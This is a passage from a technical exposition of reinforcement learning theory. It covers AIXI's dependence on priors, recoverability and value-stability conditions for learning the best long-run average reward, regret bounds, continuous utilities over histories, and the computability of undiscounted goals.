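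An undiscounted criterion would not solve the problem, although Leike and Hutter attribute it to discounting, which leaves the agent too little time to explore. The calculation requires only that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. The lower average meets both conditions if we take the expectation last. A longer horizon helps in MDPs where the agent can always revisit states, and a Bayesian agent whose horizon grows without limit becomes strongly asymptotically optimal there. But that class contains no hell, so the prior cannot give weight to environments where exploring leads to one.

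The choice of prior matters much less for pure prediction. Changing the programming language that defines the weights changes the number of errors by at most a constant, because the agent sees the same data whatever it predicts. AIXI has no such guarantee, since it may never take the actions that would correct its prior.

A programming language need not be very strange to produce a dogmatic prior. For a threshold of 0.01, a program from the ordinary language is at most 7 bits longer in the dogmatic one. Translating in the other direction adds roughly the number of bits needed to describe the ordinary language, the threshold and the chosen policy, which is small if the policy is "do nothing". Leike and Hutter say such languages should count as unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one.

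Pareto optimality does not depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This differs from the Pareto demand on reward streams, which compared time steps rather than environments. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

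To see why, suppose a rival policy does better than a given policy in some environment. The two must choose different actions after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the given policy does and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not dominate the given policy. The argument also works without discounting, because in this environment the given policy has a limit average of 1 and the rival has a limit average of 0.

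Scoring policies by their average value over all environments makes the scores depend on the prior again. For any version of AIXI, one can choose a prior that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where that version's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores close to 0, and any policy that starts differently scores close to 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

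When mistakes are permanent, an agent may never get the chance to correct a bad prior. A Bayesian can consistently accept this and answer that a prior represents what the agent believes, but that gives no reason to expect the agent to do well.

Another response is to avoid relying on one prior. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent that assigns no probability to whether its world is safe or risky and plans for the worse case. It behaves almost identically to a Bayesian agent with a correct prior in mostly risky worlds, but has substantially higher regret in fairly safe ones.

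In Heaven and Hell, planning for the worse case means tossing a fair coin. But over all computable environments, the worst case is one that gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does, so all policies score the same. To tell policies apart, someone would have to exclude some environments, and choosing which ones seems no less arbitrary than choosing a prior.

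## Environments that forgive mistakes

A learner cannot avoid traps it cannot recognize, so most theorems about learning the best long-run average reward assume the agent can recover from its mistakes. Some assume it can return to every state, others only that it can eventually earn as much as before. The weakest of these assumptions rule out traps but do not make the best average learnable.

### Getting back to a state

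In a finite MDP, recovery depends on which states the agent can reach from which others. The usual classes, from narrowest to broadest, are:

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy keeps visiting every state | A machine that works or is broken, and has at least a 10% chance of changing at each step whatever the agent does |
| Communicating | From any state, some policy reaches any other | Two rooms, where the agent can stay or switch at each step |
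| Weakly communicating | The same, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good | The two rooms plus an entrance hall that the agent must leave and cannot re-enter |
| Multichain | None | A hall with two doors that lock behind the agent, each leading to a room with no other exit |

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step for staying in one room and 0 for staying in the other. If it can switch rooms, the best limit average is 1 from every state, since it can always move to the better room. If the doors are locked, the best limit average is 1 in one room and 0 in the other, as in Heaven and Hell. But if both rooms gave 1, the best limit average would be 1 in each even with locked doors, so an agent can recover its rewards without being able to return to every state.

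Authors use these names differently. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, calls an MDP ergodic if at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. A finite MDP has this property exactly when it is communicating. If a policy keeps visiting every state, each state must be reachable from every other, and in a communicating MDP an agent that acts at random will keep visiting them all. The two connected rooms are ergodic in Hutter's sense but not in the table's, because an agent that always stays put sees only one room.

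*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses the stricter sense of "ergodic", in which the agent returns no matter what policy it follows. Majeed explains that authors usually assume ergodicity so that the same histories can occur under every policy. An agent then cannot count as optimal merely because it is stuck somewhere that a better agent would have avoided. Baumann and colleagues apply "ergodic" to reward processes instead. "Multichain" also has a narrower use, for MDPs in which some stationary policy has two or more separate sets of states that the process can settle into. Even the two connected rooms are multichain in this sense, because an agent that always stays put remains in whichever room it starts in.

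### How quickly an agent can learn a finite MDP

Hutter outlines a simple learner for communicating MDPs. Given m steps, it acts at random for about m^(2/3) of them, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. If m is a million, it explores for 10,000 steps. Its estimates are then off by about 1%, so it loses roughly another 10,000 units of reward over the remaining steps. The loss per step is therefore about 2%, and it shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3).

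These figures leave out a constant that depends on the MDP and can be very large. Suppose an agent has two actions to choose from at each step and must take 20 correct actions in a row to reach a distant state. Any wrong action sends it back to the start. An agent that acts at random needs about two million steps on average to get there once.

Cleverer exploration can reduce regret only so far. Leike and colleagues cite a lower bound on worst-case regret over T steps proportional to √(DSAT), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D is the diameter, the expected number of steps the quickest policy needs to get between the two states hardest to connect. With D = 10, S = 5 and A = 2, √(DSAT) is 10,000 for a million steps and 100,000 for a hundred million, so the bound on average loss per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, up to a constant factor.

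This lower bound is consistent with the algorithm published in 2025 whose regret grows only logarithmically in communicating MDPs. The lower bound is for the hardest MDP at each T, typically one where the best policies differ by too little to tell apart in T steps. The logarithmic bound is for a fixed MDP as T grows, so even a tiny difference eventually becomes detectable.

In the weakly communicating example, the diameter D is infinite because the agent can never return to the hall. Any guarantee stated in terms of D is therefore vacuous, even though losing access to the hall does not reduce the long-run average reward. The 2026 work on distributionally robust average reward allows for states like the hall, but the logarithmic algorithm and Boone and Tuynman's HOPE do not.

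No algorithm can extend these guarantees to all multichain MDPs, because Heaven and Hell is a multichain MDP with only three states. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that every finite multichain MDP has an optimal policy, so the obstacle is learning one.

Leike and colleagues also cite a modest extension to environments that depend on the history. The agent has a countable list of possible ways to summarize its history as a state, and it can achieve regret of about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The result requires that at least one summary on the list turn the environment into a weakly communicating MDP.

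### Getting back to a level of reward

Ryabko and Hutter base their conditions on the rewards that remain available rather than on states. They call an environment recoverable if, after every possible history, some policy still achieves the best upper average with probability 1. This rules out traps but sets no limit on how long recovery takes.

Their stronger condition, value-stability, does. They explain it by comparing two people. Person A acts badly for k steps, then realizes what the environment is and acts optimally. Person B acts optimally throughout. The environment is value-stable if A can collect as much reward as B from step k onwards, apart from a loss that becomes negligible compared with k as k grows.

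The exact definition replaces B with a fixed sequence of benchmark rewards whose average approaches the best limit average. For every k, every history of the first k steps and every margin ε, A must have a policy such that, for every n, the probability that A falls short of the benchmark by more than d(k, ε) + εn over the next n steps is at most φ(n, ε). For each ε, d(k, ε)/k must tend to zero as k grows, and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n must be finite. The functions d and φ may not depend on what happened during the first k steps.

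In an earlier version of the work, *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) use only this condition, which they call strong value-stability, and have no separate notion of recoverability.

Sequence prediction is value-stable because a wrong guess loses one reward and doesn't affect what comes next. Every finite communicating MDP is also value-stable, because getting back to a good state takes a bounded expected number of steps no matter how long the agent has been acting. More generally, an environment is value-stable if the influence of past actions on rewards fades quickly enough and the agent's expected loss from a bad start is small compared with k.

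One of Ryabko and Hutter's examples has infinitely many states. The agent stands at one of an endless row of slot machine arms, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each with its own fixed chance of giving a reward of 1. It can pull the current arm, move up one arm, or press "down" to return directly to arm 0. Moving gives no reward. If every arm has a better one somewhere above it, the optimal agent has to keep climbing, but it can climb slowly enough to be no higher than arm √k at step k. An agent that has wasted k steps can then return to arm 0 and reach the same height in about √k moves. This takes about 100 moves after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the recovery time falls from 1% of the elapsed time to 0.1%.

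### Testing one hypothesis against another

Ryabko and Hutter's main theorem is that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy, which their proof constructs. "Self-optimizing" here means that this single policy achieves the best limit average in each environment with probability 1.

The policy works through a list of the environments in the class. It takes one as its current hypothesis and acts optimally for it until the running average reward is close to the best achievable in that environment. It then picks a rival, an environment that still fits the history and has a higher best average, and acts optimally for that one. If the rewards don't rise to the rival's best average, the policy discards the rival and picks another. If they seem to, it returns to acting optimally for its current hypothesis, this time to within a smaller margin of error, and later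 tests the rival again. Because the two environments have different best averages, at least one of them no longer fits the history after finitely many rounds. If that is the current hypothesis, the policy replaces it with the next environment on the list that still fits.

Eventually the true environment, or one indistinguishable from it given the history, becomes the current hypothesis and remains so. Testing may continue forever, because there may be endlessly many rivals. Value-stability limits the reward lost to testing. In the earlier choice between "up" for 1/2 and "down" for 0, a rival environment might give a reward of 1 at every step after 20 consecutive "downs". Testing this rival gives up a total reward of 10. If the policy waits until step 100,000, the test lowers its average reward by only 0.0001, and it can schedule tests that lose more reward even later.

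When rewards are random, a history rarely contradicts an environment outright. The policy instead divides the probability that the environment gives the history by the probability under a weighted mixture of the whole class, and rules the environment out if this ratio falls below a threshold. For example, a typical sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses is about a billionth as probable under the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 60% of the time as under the correct hypothesis. For the true environment, the ratio stays above some positive number. The policy may discard the true environment at first, but it lowers the threshold after discarding an environment, so it makes this mistake only finitely often.

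### Recovery that takes too long

Suppose that in the row of arms "down" moves the agent by only one arm, arm 0 always gives 1, and the others give nothing. An agent that has climbed for k steps needs k more to return. The environment is still recoverable, since the agent can go back and pull arm 0 forever, but it isn't value-stable. If an agent with an average close to 1 at step k climbs for k steps and then returns, its average at step 3k is about 1/3. If it keeps making such trips, waiting at arm 0 between them until its average recovers, it has an upper average of 1 and a lower average of at most 1/3.

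Ryabko and Hutter prove that, for any countable class of recoverable environments, some policy achieves the best upper average in all of them. The policy assumes it is in each environment infinitely many times. Each time, it acts optimally for that environment until the running average is close to the best upper average there, or until the history makes the environment too improbable. Because the policy keeps coming back to the correct assumption, the average keeps returning to the best level, but it can fall far below that level in between.

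Their Proposition 11 shows that recoverability cannot guarantee more than this. The agent has two actions, a and b. In the plain environment, a always gives a reward of 1/2 and b always gives 0. (Ryabko and Hutter's rewards are twice as large.) For each positive integer s, there is also a variant in which b gives 1 if the agent has taken a at least s times and its longest unbroken run of b is longer than the total number of times it has taken a. Otherwise, the rewards are the same as in the plain environment.

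None of these environments contains a trap. In any variant, the agent can always take a until it has done so s times, then take b until the higher reward appears, and receive 1 per step from then on. But an agent that has taken a for k steps needs more than k steps without reward to reach that higher reward. Its catch-up loss is therefore about k, just too large for value-stability.

An agent in the plain environment cannot rule out that it is in one of the variants. Suppose it has taken action a 1,000 times. To test the variants up to s = 1,000, it has to take action b 1,001 times in a row, which lowers its average from 1/2 to just under 1/4. It can then take action a until its average is back to 0.49, but by then it has taken that action about 49,000 times in total. Testing the later variants now requires more than 49,000 b's in a row, which again lowers the average below 1/4.

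If the agent keeps testing, its lower average in the plain environment is at most 1/4, although 1/2 is achievable. If it stops testing, its average in some variant never rises above 1/2, although 1 is achievable. So no policy is self-optimizing for the whole class. Waiting longer before each test does not help, because the reward lost to each test grows as fast as the waiting time.

All these environments have short programs, so this result is directly relevant to Majeed's question. Even if we remove every environment with a trap from the computable class, no single policy achieves the best limit average in all those that remain, because recovery from mistakes can still be too slow.

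### How tight the conditions are

Value-stability is sufficient for learning, but some classes without it also have self-optimizing policies. If we remove the plain environment from Proposition 11, the agent can run longer and longer tests. It eventually finds the higher reward, and the reward it lost while testing doesn't affect its limit average.

The row of arms, with "down" moving one arm at a time, shows another way the condition can be too strict. Suppose that arm 0 gives a reward of 1 half the time and that at most one other arm gives any reward, and that arm always gives 1. None of these environments is value-stable, because an agent that has climbed for k steps may need about k steps to return. But a learner can avoid climbing too far too early by visiting arm n at around step n³ and walking back to arm 0 if arm n gives nothing. It then spends only about 1% of its first million steps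 walking, and about 0.1% of its first billion. Value-stability requires quick recovery after every history, including ones a careful learner would never produce. Ryabko and Hutter left open whether there is a meaningful condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

The restriction to countable classes also matters. One example is the task of guessing the next digit of a binary sequence, with one environment for every possible sequence. Each environment is value-stable because a wrong guess loses at most one unit of reward. But for any deterministic policy, some sequence contradicts every guess the policy makes. The theorem does not apply because the class contains uncountably many environments.

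Countability is not always necessary. Ryabko and Hutter note that learners exist for the class of all finite ergodic MDPs, which is uncountable because transition probabilities can be any real numbers between 0 and 1. Computable environments are countable, so requiring countability excludes none of them. But the self-optimizing policy for computable sequences cannot be computable, by the same argument that ruled out computable asymptotically optimal policies.

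Ryabko and Hutter also give a weak guarantee for environments with traps. They define an environment's worst-case value as the greatest lower bound, over all possible histories, of the best average that the agent can still achieve. If the best average exists after every history and any temporary losses are short enough, a single policy achieves at least the worst-case value of each environment in a countable class.

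Suppose a robot can earn 1 per step when intact and 0.6 after damaging a wheel, and nothing worse can happen to it. The policy then guarantees an average of at least 0.6, even if the robot damages the wheel while learning. But if the robot can destroy itself and earn nothing afterwards, the worst-case value is 0 and the guarantee is trivial, as it is in the Heaven and Hell example.

### What a Bayesian agent inherits

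The policy that tests rivals was designed for a proof, and a more natural agent might do as well. The 2002 theorem that Hutter used to defend AIXI partly confirms this, since it implies that the Bayesian agent is self-optimizing for every class of environments for which some policy is self-optimizing.

The proof compares policies by their regret over a fixed horizon of m steps, averaged over the class using the mixture's weights. The Bayesian agent maximizes expected reward in the mixture, so its average regret is no higher than any other policy's. Its regret in a single environment of weight w is therefore at most 1/w times the other policy's average regret.

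For example, suppose some policy's regret over m steps never exceeds √m, and the true environment has a weight of 1/1,000. The Bayesian agent's regret is then at most 1,000√m. Over 10,000 steps this bound is 100,000, which is uninformative because the agent cannot lose more than 10,000. Over ten billion steps the bound is 1% of the maximum reward.

Hutter calls it unattractive that this theorem covers a different Bayesian agent for each horizon rather than one agent that runs forever. The theorem also uses a different standard from Ryabko and Hutter's. In the earlier example where the agent waits and then collects rewards for as long as it waited, every policy has a limit average of 0, so every policy is self-optimizing by Ryabko and Hutter's definition. But the best policy for an even number of steps m earns m/2, and no single policy stays close to that for all m. We therefore cannot simply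 combine the two theorems to conclude that one Bayesian agent has sublinear regret in every value-stable environment.

A second version of Hutter's theorem uses discounting with fixed weights for each date and does cover a single agent. If some sequence of policies approaches the optimal discounted value in every environment of a class as time passes, whatever the agent did before, the Bayesian agent does so too. For finite communicating MDPs, such policies exist if the ratio of successive weights tends to 1. Quadratic discounting meets this condition because its ratio is k/(k + 2), but geometric discounting does not because its ratio is always γ. Under geometric discounting, the horizon never becomes long enough to make the loss from exploring negligible.

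### From discounted learning to undiscounted regret

Leike and colleagues prove sublinear undiscounted regret for agents that maximize discounted reward in history-dependent environments. Their main example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The agent therefore tries the policy for an environment with a 1% probability about once in a hundred draws, even if a Bayesian agent would expect to lose too much reward by trying it.

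Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal "in mean" for every countable class of environments. This means that the expected gap between the best discounted value still achievable and the agent's own discounted value tends to 0. An agent in a trap can meet this standard, as it can the similar standards in the previous section. To derive a bound on regret from this result, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable, a term they define differently from Ryabko and Hutter.

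Their definition compares two agents at step t. One has followed the optimal policy from the start, while the other has followed any policy. From step t on, both act optimally. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected discounted values tends to 0 as t grows, however bad the second agent's policy was. Recovery must therefore be fast relative to the agent's horizon. The row of arms where "down" moves one arm at a time is recoverable under Ryabko and Hutter's definition, but not under this one if the agent's horizon is short compared with t, because walking back from arm t takes up nearly all the time the agent cares about.

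The theorem also assumes that the discount weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … meet three conditions:

- Every weight is positive.
- The weights decrease over time.
- For every ε > 0, the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight grows more slowly than the agent's age.

If an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment is recoverable and the discount meets these conditions, then the agent's undiscounted regret is sublinear.

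Under power discounting, including quadratic discounting, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. This violates the theorem's third condition, so the theorem doesn't apply. Leike and colleagues point out that its conclusion can then fail, because the agent may repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its horizon, and therefore of its life so far, exploring.

Geometric discounting meets all three conditions but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose an agent in the wrong room has to walk ten steps without reward to reach a room that gives a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.95, the agent loses 40% of the available value, no matter how long it has been running. The environment is therefore not recoverable, even though losing ten steps of reward doesn't change the limit average.

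Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^(−√t)/√t as a compromise. The effective horizon then grows roughly with the square root of the agent's age, from about 140 steps at step 10,000 to about 1,390 at step 1,000,000. The ten-step walk loses about 5% of the value at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. Whenever the horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable in their sense, even if the agent cannot observe the state directly.

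The proof's regret bound shows why the third condition matters. For any small ε, the regret over m steps is at most the sum of a constant, about εm, and the horizon at step m that covers all but a fraction ε of the weight. With m = 1,000,000 and ε = 1%, the last two terms total about 19,000 under the compromise discount, or 2% of the steps. Under quadratic discounting, that horizon is 99 times the agent's age, so the last term alone is 99 million.

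Two of Hutter's results together imply that quadratic discounting is still adequate for finite communicating MDPs. The second version of the 2002 theorem shows that the Bayesian agent's discounted value approaches the optimum, which in such an MDP approaches the best long-run average. Hutter's theorem on when discounted value determines average value then shows that the agent's expected running average approaches the same number. Regret is therefore sublinear for a countable class of these MDPs. For history-dependent environments, however, the discount that agrees best with the limit average lies just outside the range that Leike and colleagues' theorem covers.

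Sublinear regret does not imply asymptotic optimality. Suppose a bandit has one arm that always gives 1 and one that always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in a million steps, so its regret is logarithmic. But under geometric discounting, its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value at each mistake. Because the mistakes never stop, this gap does not converge to zero.

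### What remains outside

These theorems cover a much wider range of environments than finite MDPs, but they leave out a substantial part of the computable class. Any computable environment in which the agent can achieve a positive long-run average reward can be turned into one with a trap by adding a rule that ends all reward forever if the agent takes a particular first action it can do without. The rule lengthens the environment's program by at most a fixed number of bits, c, so the new environment's weight in AIXI's prior is at least 2⁻ᶜ times the original's. If c is 20, this factor is about a millionth, but it is the same for simple and complicated environments. Traps therefore also occur in environments simple enough to matter.

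Other computable environments have no traps but are still not value-stable. Recovery may take too long, as in Proposition 11, or there may be no best limit average to recover, as in the environment that gives the doubling-run stream whatever the agent does. That environment is still recoverable, because its upper average is always 2/3. AIXI's mixture is not recoverable, because it includes one environment that always gives 1 and another that always gives 0, so no policy has the same upper average in almost every run.

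Cohen and colleagues hope their results on destruction and incapacity cast doubt on how widely results that assume ergodicity apply, but they acknowledge that the assumption has led to useful designs. They compare the problem to raising children. Parents accept that a child might break an arm but not a neck, and they keep the child's surroundings nearly ergodic for years so that the child can explore safely and learn which unknown risks to avoid later.

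Hutter says the real world is not ergodic because, for example, "losing an arm is irreversible". By Ryabko and Hutter's definition, a world where this can happen is still recoverable if a one-armed agent can eventually earn as much reward per step as a two-armed one. If it cannot, an agent that loses an arm will never make up the difference, whatever else it learns about the world.

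## Continuity and computability of undiscounted goals

The criteria so far all rank streams of rewards. A more general approach drops the rewards and assigns a utility directly to each infinite history, so the goal can be almost anything, such as finding a diamond or never breaking a vase. If the utility is bounded and measurable, it has an expectation in every environment, and the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts. But an optimal policy may not exist, and the usual condition that guarantees one reintroduces a time scale.

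### Utilities over whole histories

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalize AIXI to utilities of this kind. They require the utility to be continuous, meaning that histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal utility. More exactly, for every history h and every ε > 0, there is a step n such that every history that agrees with h up to step n has a utility within ε of h's.

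Suppose the utility is 1/k if the agent first finds a diamond at step k, and 0 if it never finds one. This utility is continuous. For example, if two histories contain no diamond in the first 100 steps, their utilities differ by less than 0.01. A utility that is 1 if the agent ever finds a diamond and 0 otherwise is not continuous. Two histories can agree for a million steps and differ in utility by 1 if the agent finds a diamond just afterwards in one and never does in the other.

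With finitely many actions and observations, a single n works for all histories. If none did, for some ε there would be finite histories of every length whose continuations still differed in utility by more than ε. Infinitely many of these would share the same first step, infinitely many of those the same second step, and so on. These shared steps would form an infinite history at which the utility is not continuous.

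A similar argument shows that an optimal policy exists. Take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum. Infinitely many of them choose the same first action, infinitely many of those agree on how to respond to every possible first observation, and so on. For any number of steps, the policy that makes all these shared choices agrees with policies in the sequence whose expected utilities are arbitrarily close to the supremum, so by continuity its own expected utility equals the supremum.

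This argument can fail without continuity, as Wyeth and Hutter show with "wait or take" under total reward. The later a policy takes, the longer it agrees with the policy of always waiting, which earns nothing.

A continuous utility is bounded when there are finitely many actions and observations, so de Blanc's theorem about unbounded utilities does not apply.

### What continuity costs

Because one n works for all histories, events after step n can change a continuous utility by at most ε. This is effectively discounting, even if there are no rewards. For the geometrically discounted return with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, n is 90. For another utility, n might be a billion, but some such n exists for every ε > 0.

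An agent with any continuous utility that depends only on rewards and ranks 1, 1, 1, … above 0, 0, 0, … chooses "left" over "right" for every large enough N. As N grows, the reward stream from going left agrees with 1, 1, 1, … for longer, and the stream from going right agrees with 0, 0, 0, … for longer. Because the utility is continuous, the utilities of these two streams approach those of the constant streams.

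A continuous utility that does not depend on any finite beginning of a history is constant. To prove this, take any two histories and join the first n steps of the first to the rest of the second. The combined history differs from the second only in a finite beginning, so it has the same utility as the second. But it agrees with the first for n steps, so by continuity its utility approaches the first's as n grows. The two histories therefore have equal utility. The lower and upper averages and Banach limits do not depend on any finite beginning and are not constant, so they are not continuous.

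Wyeth and Hutter remark that goals of this kind often have no optimal policy. Some do, such as the goal of pressing a button infinitely often, for which pressing it at every step is optimal.

Continuity also conflicts with anonymity, the condition that swapping the rewards of two time steps does not change a stream's utility. Under anonymity, a stream whose only reward is a 1 has the same utility whenever that reward comes. The later it comes, the longer the stream agrees with 0, 0, 0, …, so by continuity this utility must equal that of the all-zero stream.

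If rewards are either 0 or 1, a continuous and anonymous utility is constant. The stream 0, 1, 0, 1, … contains infinitely many 0s and 1s, so repeated swaps can give it any finite beginning, and by anonymity they don't change its utility. Every stream therefore agrees with some reordering of 0, 1, 0, 1, … for as long as we like, so by continuity it has the same utility. Diamond's theorem uses a weaker form of continuity, which the lower average satisfies.

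Utility does not need to be continuous for an optimal policy to exist. The existence argument still works if utility jumps at a limiting history, provided that this history is at least as good as the histories that approach it by agreeing with it for more and more steps. "Never break a vase" meets this condition, because if the vase is intact for the first n steps for every n, it never breaks.

A utility can meet this weaker condition without discounting. Let the loss at each step be 1 minus the reward, and let the utility be 2^(−total loss), or 0 if the total loss is infinite. A loss of 1 halves the utility whether it occurs at step 1 or step 1,000. This utility is defined for every reward stream and has an optimal policy in every environment with finitely many actions and observations. It also ranks right above left for every N, with utilities of 2⁻ᴺ and 0. But a steady reward of 0.99 has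 an infinite total loss, so its utility is 0, the same as for no reward. The criterion is therefore useful only where the agent has some chance of keeping its total loss finite.

### When an environment stops producing observations

AIXI's hypotheses include programs that may stop producing observations, because no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. After some history, a hypothesis might assign the possible next observations a total probability of 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter compare two ways to interpret the missing 0.1.

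The usual interpretation of the missing probability is that the interaction ends, which many authors describe as the agent's death. The designer then has to assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones. The alternative is that the hypothesis does not specify what happens next, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over all ways of assigning the missing probability.

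In one of their examples, the agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward. Whenever it chooses 2, the environment has a one in two chance of stopping before giving the reward. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. If stopping means death, always choosing 1 is worth 1 and always choosing 2 is worth 2/3. In the worst-case interpretation, the missing rewards are all 1, the lowest possible, so always choosing 2 is worth 4/3.

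The disagreement comes from treating death as a reward of 0, which is lower than any reward the environment can give. If we subtract 1 from every reward, always choosing 1 has value 0 and always choosing 2 has value 1/3 under both interpretations. This subtraction reverses the ranking under the death interpretation but not under the other. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations give the same discounted value whenever 0 is the lowest possible reward.

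In a post about the work, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth doubts that anyone has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the alternative also has a weakness, because ignorance alone does not justify planning for the worst.

The worst-case interpretation makes some values easier to approximate. A program approximates a number from below if it outputs rising estimates that converge to the number, even if it never shows how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility is continuous, non-negative and approximable from below, then the worst-case value of the optimal policy is also approximable from below. A program can approximate this value by scoring longer and longer finite histories by their worst continuations and keeping the highest expected score found for any policy.

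This can fail under the death interpretation if rewards may be negative. If no reward is positive, for example, looking further ahead can only lower the estimate, so the program approximates the value from above and typically cannot approximate it from below. The result also concerns value before the agent has observed anything. Updating on a history requires dividing by its probability, which the program can only approximate from below, so the estimates may no longer rise steadily. The agent can skip the division because multiplying all values by the same positive number does not change which policy is best.

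### Levels of uncomputability

A computable utility is continuous, because a program that calculates it to within ε has to stop after reading a finite part of the history. The lower average is not continuous, so it is not computable. But AIXI is not computable even with discounting, so it is more useful to compare how far each goal is from being computable.

Logicians sort such problems into levels:

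- At level 1, a program calculates the answer and stops.
- At level 2, a program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, or gets as close as desired, but never signals that it has done so. Such answers are called limit computable. For example, a program can answer whether another program halts by guessing "no" and switching to "yes" if it does.
- At level 3, the program that revises its answer also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always knows whether an ordinary program halts.
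- At level 4, it needs a stronger oracle, which knows whether programs that use the first oracle halt.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent should be no higher than level 2, since no ordinary program can approach anything above it. They prove that these levels are sufficient:

| Agent | Near-optimal policy | Exactly optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment, with discounting or a fixed lifetime | 1 | 2 |
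| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 2 | 3 |
| AIXI with discounting, original definition | 3 | 4 |
| AIXI with discounting, revised definition | 2 | 3 |

The first row assumes that the environment never stops and that a program can calculate the discount. The agent can come within ε of the optimum by ignoring everything after the step where the remaining weight is small enough, and searching the finite number of possibilities before it. An exact optimum is harder because two actions may have the same value, and calculating both values more and more precisely never proves that they are equal.

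The original definition of AIXI's infinite-horizon value counts only rewards from runs that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while another gives 0.01 and the interaction continues forever with no further reward. The original definition assigns the second action a higher value. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so it assigns the first action a higher value. Estimates of the revised value rise as they include more future steps, so the revised agent is one level lower. Under this definition, an agent with an infinite discounted future needs no higher a level than one with a fixed lifetime.

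Leike and Hutter show that, for some programming languages, no near-optimal policy under the original definition is limit computable, so the difference between the definitions is not just due to weak proofs.

### Average reward with hidden states

Undiscounted goals can be harder even in a finite environment that the agent knows. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) has finitely many states, but the agent's signals may not fully identify the current one. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. This holds for both discounted and average reward.

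Discounting matters if an approximate answer is enough. An algorithm can approximate the best discounted value by planning over a long but finite horizon. Madani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can approximate either the best average reward or the best undiscounted total in every POMDP.

The proof in an earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999), starts from probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. No algorithm can decide whether some string makes such a machine accept with a probability above a given threshold. An agent that receives no informative signals faces much the same problem, since it can only choose a string of actions. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows directly that a good enough approximation of the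 best average reward would reveal whether a given program halts.

The best average reward is still only one level harder to compute than the best discounted value. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, prove that for every margin ε, some finite-memory policy comes within ε of the best average. An algorithm can therefore list all the finite-memory policies, calculate the average reward of each, and record the highest so far. That record converges to the best average from below, so the best average is limit computable. An agent that receives no informative signals can come within ε by eventually repeating a fixed cycle of actions.

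This is somewhat surprising, because other long-run goals sometimes require infinite memory. Chatterjee and colleagues point to problems in which the agent must make certain states recur, or stop recurring, in the right pattern. In some of these problems, a policy with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1, but every policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) note in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* that the best average in a finite POMDP is also the limit of the best discounted values as γ approaches 1. (The best average is the same whether the expectation is taken before or after the limit.) An algorithm could calculate the best discounted value for γ = 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, and the results would converge to the best average. But there is no general way to calculate how close to 1 γ has to be for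 a given accuracy.

Some restricted classes avoid the problem. Asadi and colleagues give an approximation algorithm for POMDPs in which the agent has a positive chance of learning each new state. Its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general. Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2024), in *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs*, show that an algorithm can approximate the best average for a class in which the agent observes nothing, though the exact problem remains undecidable. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) gives a similar result for a class of hidden-state games whose long-run value does not depend on the starting beliefs. This result requires certain numbers in the condition that defines the class to be computable.

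### Averages in general computable environments

The environments in AIXI's class can have infinitely many states, which makes undiscounted goals much harder. Even when there are no choices to make, it is hard to tell whether a computable stream has a limit average. It has one if, for every margin, there is some step after which the running average always stays within that margin of a single value. *Normal numbers and subsets of N with given densities* (1994) shows that this alternation of "every", "some" and "always" is unavoidable when describing which streams of 0s and 1s have a limit average.

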